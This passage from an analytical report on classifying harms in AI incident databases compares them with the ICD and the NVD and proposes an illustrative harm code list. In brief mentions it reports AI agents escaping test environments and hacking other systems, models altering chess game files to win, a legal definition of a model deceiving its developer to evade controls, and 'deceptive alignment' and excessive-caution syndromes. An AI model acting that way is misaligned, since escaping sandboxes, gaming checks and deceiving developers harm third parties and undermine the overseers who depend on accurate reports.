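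These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation with plausible margins of error. Exposure grew while the harm rate fell in 59% of runs, and the harm rate rose without a fall in exposure in 10%. In the remaining 32%, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

Most harms never reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and get the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If half the cases passed each of these six steps, only one in 64 would reach the database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a case has the best chance if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, and if the victim speaks English and complains in public. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that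 penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Its owner might eventually replace it without anyone having described the problem.

The AIID's coverage also depends partly on chance. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named people had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions, and most of these people seem to have submitted articles they happened to read.

Harms that journalists overlook are probably also missing from lists of categories, because people write those lists with known cases in mind. Suppose that 30% of AI harms are of unlisted kinds, and that one in 1,000 of these reaches the database, compared with one in 200 of the listed kinds. Coders who classified every record correctly would then put only about 8% of them in "Other".

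One argument for residual categories is that they reveal new problems, but incomplete coverage weakens it because they can reveal only problems that somebody has reported. Incomplete coverage weakens the alternatives just as much, since coders would apply a nomenclature or a second taxonomy to the same incomplete records. Hospital data also miss some cases, because people with minor illnesses often don't see a doctor, but the problem is milder. For harms too private or too widespread to make the news, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

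### Allegations, causes and intent

A doctor who certifies a death can usually consult the patient's medical records, and sometimes autopsy results. Someone coding an AI incident may have only a newspaper article or one side of a lawsuit. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. If a company knows which model it used but hasn't published this, the fact is unavailable. The contents of destroyed system logs may be unattainable. It may also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Compulsory reporting could supply many of the unavailable facts, but incident databases will always need an "unspecified" category for the unattainable ones.

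The database could also record why a fact is missing, so that editors know which records to check again. An editor should recheck the record of the Toyooka bus crash, because investigators may still find the cause, but has little reason to recheck a record whose missing facts no longer exist.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. For 112 incidents (8.4%), the reports did not support any category of harm to an individual. This figure probably understates how often information is missing, because the researchers intended to include only incidents with enough detail to code a harm and a failure. Leaving out poorly documented incidents makes the "unspecified" category smaller without adding any information about them.

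Coders also need a rule for choosing among several causes. Mortality statisticians choose the underlying cause, which comes first in the chain of events, whereas Jiao and colleagues chose the failure closest to the harm. In one of their examples, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the detector's error as the primary failure and the lack of a human check as a contributing one. But the missing check came later and was closer to the harm, so another coder could reasonably have chosen it as the primary failure under the same rule.

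Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed somewhat less about failures than about harms before they settled their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.67 for failures and 0.73 for harms. The researchers treat their findings about failures as provisional.

Many AI harms are also deliberate. Malicious use was the primary failure in 228 of the 1,331 incidents, or 17%. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The app did what its users wanted, so a coder looking for a technical failure might find none. Paeth and colleagues concede that coders need not apply GMF, the AIID's taxonomy of technical causes, to such incidents.

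Neither of the ICD's two residual categories fits this case. "Unspecified" would be wrong because the record is clear, and "other specified" would imply that the app had some unusual fault. A taxonomy of causes therefore also needs a "not applicable" label. Without one, editors looking through "other" for new technical faults would find many cases of people using working software to hurt someone.

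The ICD can still be a model for classifying AI incidents that involve deliberate harm, because its chapter on external causes separates accidents, self-harm and assaults, and has codes for events of undetermined intent. But fraudsters adapt to countermeasures much faster than most diseases change. If video platforms learn to detect fake surgeons, advertisers of false remedies may switch to fake patients. A list of deliberate harms will therefore probably need new categories more often than a list of diseases, which strengthens the case for an "other specified" category that somebody reads regularly.

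Trends in attacks are also harder to measure because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Harms that companies need not report

Mortality statistics include a death whatever its cause, but companies have to report an AI incident only if it meets a legal definition. Sidhu and colleagues quote the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers four outcomes:

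- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list has no heading for other serious harms. It is also narrower than the OECD's list, which includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

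This reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. In July 2026, however, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Union didn't mention the reporting duty in the postponement, but the duty probably has little effect until the law classes some systems as high-risk. A separate duty covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

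The reporting duty for high-risk systems would probably not cover either of the two November incidents if it happened in the EU after those dates. Video-editing software is not normally high-risk, so nobody would have to report the surgeon's video. The Act leaves self-driving vehicles largely to separate vehicle laws, so the bus crash would probably not have to be reported under this duty either.

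The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, and each counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

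Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027.

Some serious events fall outside this list. The theft of a model's weights would not qualify under the first heading if nobody was hurt. A thousand separate cases of psychological harm would not qualify as a catastrophe either, because the threshold applies to a single incident, so whether anyone has to report them depends on what is counted as one incident.

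There are good reasons to keep a legal list closed. A company that could be fined needs to know what it must report, and a vague heading could bring officials too many trivial reports. But a reporting duty can include a residual category. In American drug trials, the definition of a serious side effect lists outcomes such as death and hospital admission, and adds other important medical events that a doctor judges to endanger the patient.

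The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act added a residual category, though for types of technology rather than harms. It is the last in a list of codes that show which AI systems each inspection body is competent to assess, and it covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Agentic AI systems carry out tasks on their own and are already common, so this code may soon be one of the most used on the list. It also sometimes takes precedence over a named code. The code for systems that learn from their environment excludes any that belong under the residual, whereas an ICD residual includes only cases that the named categories don't cover. The Commission can add or withdraw codes without a new law, so it could give agents their own code.

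If an authority receives only reports of listed harms, its statistics can't show how many harms are missing from the list. The AIID's editors learned more because they kept reports that did not meet their definition of an incident, and by 2022 they had a backlog of them. McGregor and colleagues give the example of an article about small changes to street signs that fooled image recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. At least nine reports described Israeli forces' use of facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians, but the editors knew of no case of mistaken identity. They created a class called "issues" for such reports.

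The backlog was in effect a residual category for the whole database, and reading it led to a useful new class. Closed legal lists strengthen the case for residual categories in public databases, because those databases may be the only place where anyone records an unlisted harm.

### Harm, cause and mode in patient safety

The part of the ICD that most resembles an AI incident database covers injuries from health care. These are also harms that people cause with tools, sometimes by mistake and sometimes while doing everything correctly. In the ICD-11, coders describe each injury in three linked parts: the harm to the patient, its cause (such as a drug, device or operation), and the mode, which is how the cause led to the harm.

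Imagine two patients with bleeding in the stomach after taking a blood thinner. A nurse gave the first patient ten times the prescribed dose. The second received the correct dose and had a bad reaction. The harm and the cause are the same for both, and only the mode differs. The same three parts suit AI incidents:

| Case | Harm | Cause | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | Stomach bleeding | Blood thinner | Overdose |
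| Second patient | Stomach bleeding | Blood thinner | Harm despite correct dose |
| The surgeon's video | Damaged reputation | Video-editing AI | Deliberate impersonation |
| The Toyooka bus | Damaged property | Self-driving bus | Unspecified |

When the software in an incident worked correctly, a coder using GMF has to invent a failure or leave the field empty. The ICD-11 avoids this problem with its code for a correct dose, which lets the coder record that no dosing error occurred. It also has separate codes for mistakes in care that caused no injury, such as a harmless overdose. The AIID could code its near misses separately in the same way, so that they don't inflate the count of harms.

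Coding each part of the description separately also keeps a gap in one part from affecting the others. Suppose that coders can't find a named category for the harm in 10% of incidents, for the cause in 5% and for the mode in 40%, and that these gaps are independent. If each incident had a single code that combined all three, only 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 51% of incidents would get a fully specific code, and the other 49% would need some kind of residual. With separate codes, only 10% of incidents would be residual in a table of harms, regardless of gaps in the mode.

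This supports residual categories but also favours having more than one list, as the AIID does. Unlike the AIID's lists, the ICD-11's three lists belong to one scheme, and every coder combines them by the same rules. AI incidents would be harder to code this way than hospital injuries, because hospital staff usually know which drug they gave, while the public may never learn which AI model produced a video.

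### How security analysts code software flaws

The second close parallel is the US National Vulnerability Database, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes information about security flaws in software. Analysts label each flaw with a type of weakness, such as a failure to check what a user has typed. The database takes these types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a much longer public list.

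The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has two residual labels. "NVD-CWE-Other" is for a flaw whose type is not in the part of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) that the database uses, and "NVD-CWE-noinfo" is for a flaw that has not been described in enough detail to classify. They match the ICD's "other specified" and "unspecified" almost exactly. The distinction is evidently practical outside medicine, even for software, which changes quickly and whose makers often publish little about its flaws. AI incidents occur in much the same conditions.

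"Other" also limits analysts less here than in most databases, because an analyst who needs more detail can look for the flaw's type in the full list.

A residual share also depends on how many records analysts have coded. In 2024 NIST fell far behind with its analysis, leaving thousands of new records without a weakness type. Suppose analysts have coded 700 of 1,000 records and given 175 of them one of the two residual labels. The residual share is 25% of the coded records but only 17.5% of all records. The 300 uncoded records do not belong under "no information", because an analyst might classify them easily. The AIID would need a separate "not yet coded" status for its hand-made labels, since CSET's second edition covers only about a sixth of the incidents.

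The vulnerability database also has a simpler unit to count. A flaw normally gets one record, no matter how often criminals exploit it. Incident databases could use the same unit for technical failures and link each crash or wrongful accusation to the flaw that caused it. They would still need another unit for cases like the surgeon's video, where the software may have had no flaw.

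## An ICD-style list of harms applied to AI incidents

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to add the ICD's two kinds of residual category to an AI incident database. Several researchers have borrowed other ideas from medicine, but most of them classify what is wrong with an AI system rather than the harm done to people.

### What researchers have borrowed from medicine

The comparison between AI faults and mental illness dates back to at least 2018. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, published that year, starts from four signs that psychiatrists use to identify a disorder (unusual behaviour, distress, dysfunction and danger) and points to the DSM as a comprehensive framework for assessing them.

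*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) goes further and describes 32 "dysfunctions" of AI systems, with diagnostic criteria in the style of a psychiatric manual. "Hypertrophic superego syndrome", for example, is moral caution so extreme that the system becomes useless. In a pilot study, 12 people chose diagnoses for 20 real incidents. On average, 83.8% of their answers matched the most popular one, and kappa for a pair of experts was 0.70. But each question offered only three diagnoses, so even random answers would have matched the most popular one nearly half the time. There was also no "other" option. In 2012, a failure of Knight Capital's trading software lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Participants could attribute this incident to seeing false patterns, to output that degrades into chaos or to pursuing the opposite of its goals, but not to an ordinary software bug.

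*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the most explicit appeal to the ICD. It calls for a classification of model conditions "analogous to how the ICD and DSM organize human diseases" and defines five syndromes. A model with "deceptive alignment syndrome", for instance, behaves well during evaluation but pursues other goals once people use it. Each definition lists required features, alternative explanations to rule out and the impairment that an examiner must demonstrate, so that two examiners should reach the same diagnosis. This borrows more from the DSM's criteria than from the ICD's structure. None of the five is a residual category, so a faulty model that fits none of them gets no diagnosis.

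A companion paper, *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), sorts 20 cases into five categories by mechanism. The last category, "Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions", gathers edge cases and lessons about method. It works much like a residual category and holds five of the 20 cases. One concerns models that tried to win at chess by altering the game's files, and another, which has little in common with it, concerns how the choice of measurement can reverse a diagnosis. The five categories contain 21 entries because one case is in two of them, so the scheme would need a rule for choosing a main category before anyone could use it for counting. Eight of the 20 cases also come from a single AI agent, so the size of a category is weak evidence of how common a fault is. Jeong calls the scheme a working hypothesis and expects that new cases may require new categories.

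*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on the morbidity and mortality conferences where surgeons reconstruct what went wrong in a case without assigning blame. Reviewers of a clinical AI failure would record its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one example, a doctor needs an antibiotic for a patient on a blood thinner (trigger). The AI overlooks an interaction between the drugs (mechanism) and recommends an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding (effect). The corrective actions include an automatic check for drug interactions.

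The reviewers describe each part in their own words, so they don't yet need an "other" category. Mui and colleagues call the classification "provisional and iteratively refined" and expect hospitals to derive categories from recurring descriptions. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications of five illustrative cases, but both helped write the paper, so it is unclear how often outsiders would agree. The framework's handling of missing information is its most useful idea for incident databases. If nobody kept the logs or knows which model was in use, reviewers record the gap and may treat it as a weakness in the hospital's oversight that needs correcting.

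The closest borrowing for incident databases is by Mengesha and colleagues, who took their case definitions and the idea of exposure from epidemiology. Their "unclassifiable" outcome is for trends that lack good evidence, not for incidents that fit no category.

### A short list as an illustration

The list below is only an illustration. Its ten headings are the harm categories from the first version of MIT's tracker, as Mylius listed them on the AI Incident Database's blog. He added them because MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk and has no specific categories for physical harm or financial loss. The codes and subdivisions are invented. Hoffmann and Frase recommend this kind of adaptation.

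| Code | Category | .1 | .2 | .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H01 | Physical harm | Death | Injury | Illness |
| H02 | Damage to infrastructure | Energy or water | Transport or communications | |
| H03 | Damage to property | Vehicles or buildings | Data or software | |
| H04 | Financial loss | Fraud | Lost pay, benefits or credit | Business losses |
| H05 | Environmental damage | Pollution | Harm to wildlife | |
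| H06 | Toxic or malicious content | Impersonation | Sexual images | Hate or threats |
| H07 | Differential treatment | By ethnicity or nationality | By sex | By age or disability |
| H08 | Human or civil rights | False accusation or arrest | Loss of free expression | |
| H09 | Harm to democratic norms | Deceiving voters | Obstructing voters | |
| H10 | Privacy infringement | Leaked data | Covert surveillance | |

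As in the ICD-10, every category also has the endings .8 for "other specified" and .9 for "unspecified". Two more codes apply to the whole list. H98 is for a well-described harm that belongs in none of the ten categories, and H99 is for a report that doesn't reveal what kind of harm occurred. In total, the list has 24 named codes and 22 residual ones.

A coder would work through four steps:

1. Check that the event meets the database's definition of an incident.
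2. List the harms that the reports describe or allege.
3. Choose the most severe one as the main harm, which is the only one that counts towards the totals.
4. Give it the most specific code that fits, and add a second code for another harm if necessary.

Jiao and colleagues had already given each incident two codes, one for harm to an individual and one for harm to a population or institution.

The third step requires judgement. The MIT AI Risk Repository's severity ratings aren't enough to identify the main harm, because Mylius doesn't claim that the levels are equivalent across categories. A rating of 4 for financial loss may not be worse than a 3 for privacy.

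Some incidents are easy to code. The surgeon's video goes to H06.1, but this doesn't test the list, because that subdivision was based on the video. The Toyooka bus hit a wall, so its code is H03.1. The cause is unknown, but this doesn't affect the code because the list classifies harms.

### Four harder cases

Two careful coders could easily disagree about the following incidents:

| Incident | Coder A | Coder B |
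|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | H08.1, false accusation | H08.8, other specified harm to rights |
| YouTube recommendations | H09.1, deceiving voters | H09.8, other specified harm to democratic norms |
| AI agents that entered other systems | H98, other specified harm | H99, unspecified harm |
| Closing of decomp.dev | H98, other specified harm | Not an incident |

In the Dutch case, the reports contain evidence of false accusations of fraud, severe financial hardship, discrimination and the removal of children from their families. Coder A considers the accusations the main harm because the others followed from them. But the rule is to code the most severe harm, and Coder B thinks losing a child is worse than being accused. The list has no code for the loss of a child, so B chooses H08.8 and writes "children placed in foster care after false accusations". Both coders count the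 case under human or civil rights, so their disagreement wouldn't change a table of the ten categories.

Either coder could add discrimination as a second code. Paeth and colleagues call the algorithm discriminatory but don't say against whom, so a coder with only their summary would have to use H07.9, "unspecified". With a fuller report, the coder could replace that with a specific code.

Incident 348 concerns YouTube's alleged promotion of content about election fraud. Coder A reads "deceiving voters" broadly and codes the harm as H09.1. Coder B points out that the viewers already doubted the result, and codes it as H09.8 with the description "reinforced distrust of an election result". An inclusion note under H09.1 could settle the disagreement for later cases.

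A third coder would be wrong to choose H09.9 because Paeth and colleagues consider it unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm. Their doubt is about whether the harm occurred, not what kind of harm is alleged. The database should record that doubt in a separate field, or "unspecified" will mix vague reports with disputed ones.

In the third case, Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If the agents had copied personal data, the code would be H10.1, and if they had damaged files, it would be H03.2. A coder who knows only that they got in has to decide whether unauthorised entry is itself a harm. Coder A thinks it is, as with a burglar who takes nothing, and chooses H98. Coder B thinks the harm depends on what the agents did inside, which is unknown, and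 chooses H99.

This disagreement matters more than the first two because the codes lead to different responses. Several cases under H98 would suggest that the list needs a code for intrusions, while cases under H99 would suggest waiting for the investigations. The editors should therefore decide once which code applies and write the decision into the notes for both.

The last case involves no malfunction. Volunteers used to spend years rebuilding the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, and by October 2026 hobbyists were doing this with AI. 404 Media (October 2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing and that its announcement blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. Coder A counts the loss of a community as a harm to people and chooses H98. Coder B thinks people losing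 interest in a hobby, or no longer needing to cooperate, is a social change and leaves the case out. The OECD's definition includes harm to communities, which supports Coder A's choice, though it probably wasn't written with hobbies in mind.

If Coder A's choices stand, H98 contains both AI agents breaking into computers and the closure of a website for video game enthusiasts. A count of H98 cases would be meaningless without a description of each one.

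### Rules for the residuals

**Every "other specified" code needs a written description.** The coder should name the harm and the victim, quote the passage that supports them, and say which named code is nearest and why it doesn't fit. Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between fixed categories and free text as an open problem. Requiring text only for residual cases would keep the extra work small. Stricter rules are also workable. In *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, one coder gave a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label, and a second coder independently coded a fixed 10% sample. The reason for rejecting the nearest code is especially useful because it separates cases that almost fit a named code, such as Coder B's reading of Incident 348, from harms that resemble nothing on the list.

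**Somebody should read the "other specified" cases twice a year.** Otherwise a common problem can go unnoticed there for years, as happened with "eating disorder not otherwise specified". If a tenth of the AIID's roughly 590 new incidents a year received an "other specified" code, reading them would take about ten hours. The reader would move miscoded cases to named codes, clarify the notes where coders had disagreed, and group the remaining cases by kind. They should also check a few cases from neighbouring named codes, since some coders will have forced similar incidents into them.

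**A kind of harm should get its own code after ten incidents in two years, from at least three unconnected sources.** Ten is only an example, but it is low enough to be useful, since it is less than 1% of new incidents at the AIID's present rate. Requiring unconnected sources prevents one group of fraudsters from creating a category with a single campaign. The editors could start using the code at once but leave it out of published tables until it had 25 incidents.

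Psychological harm, which is not among the ten headings, would probably have passed this threshold quickly. CSET's coders found it in about 18% of early incidents. At that rate, it would appear in about 106 of the AIID's new incidents each year, including near misses. Even if it were the main harm in only a tenth of those, H98 would receive more than ten such cases a year.

The editors should make an exception for severe harms. If AI agents broke into a hospital's systems, waiting for nine more cases before adding a code would be unreasonable. The AIID's editors can add a code immediately, so they don't need to keep any in reserve. Medical classifications have reason to be slower. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times called it "far too early" to add diagnoses such as chatbot addiction to the DSM and ICD because there were very few systematic studies. Adding a code for a kind of incident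 is a much weaker claim than adding a diagnosis, because it doesn't imply that the cases share a cause or need the same treatment.

**Editors should use "unspecified" cases to measure the quality of reports and never count them towards a new code.** Suppose that H01.9, for unspecified physical harm, covers 4 of 80 cases of physical harm one year and 16 of 80 the next. New subdivisions wouldn't help. The editors should find out whether the vague reports came from particular outlets, languages or companies, and ask for better information. They shouldn't set a target for the share of unspecified cases, because coders could meet it by guessing.

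The confidence ratings from Mylius's classifier could help detect some guessing. If many incidents with low ratings have specific codes, the "unspecified" share is probably too low.

### Objections from each of the three views

By the ICD's standards, the list's residual categories are sound but the rest is careless. WHO recommends counting cases before choosing categories, and nobody has done that here. Infrastructure and the environment each have a heading that may hold few incidents, while psychological harm has no heading. The headings also mix principles of classification. "Toxic or malicious content" describes what a system produced, while "financial loss" describes what happened to a victim, so a fake advert that tricks people out of their savings fits both. The ICD settles many such conflicts with exclusion notes and priority rules, but this list leaves each coder to judge which harm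 is most severe, which will probably lower agreement between coders.

A supporter of nomenclatures would object that the written descriptions try to name new concepts without any of the discipline that naming requires. One coder will write "intrusion by an AI agent" and another "unauthorised access to a third party's computers", and a search for either phrase will miss the incidents described with the other. The first nine incidents of any new kind will have no code of their own, and the meaning of H98 will change each time the editors add a new code. The editors could meet most of these objections by giving each new kind of harm a permanent identifier when it first appears and using H98 only in published tables. But then they would have to find and merge duplicates, as SNOMED CT's editors do.

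Someone who prefers several taxonomies would say that harm is the wrong basis for classifying the AI agent cases. What matters most in those cases may be that the agents got out of a test environment, which a taxonomy of causes could record even while the harm remains unclear. Choosing a main harm also hides a value judgement. The two coders of the Dutch case disagree about what is worst for a family, and a database that hosts both answers would preserve the disagreement. The AI Incident Database's policy also discourages taxonomies that largely duplicate existing ones, and this list takes its headings from MIT's tracker.

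The strongest worry about such a list is that making it official could limit what companies report. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* calls for a "standardized and authoritative classification system" for AI incidents. If governments adopted a list of harms for that purpose, companies might report only what was needed to choose a code, and the database would lack the facts needed to classify incidents by cause.
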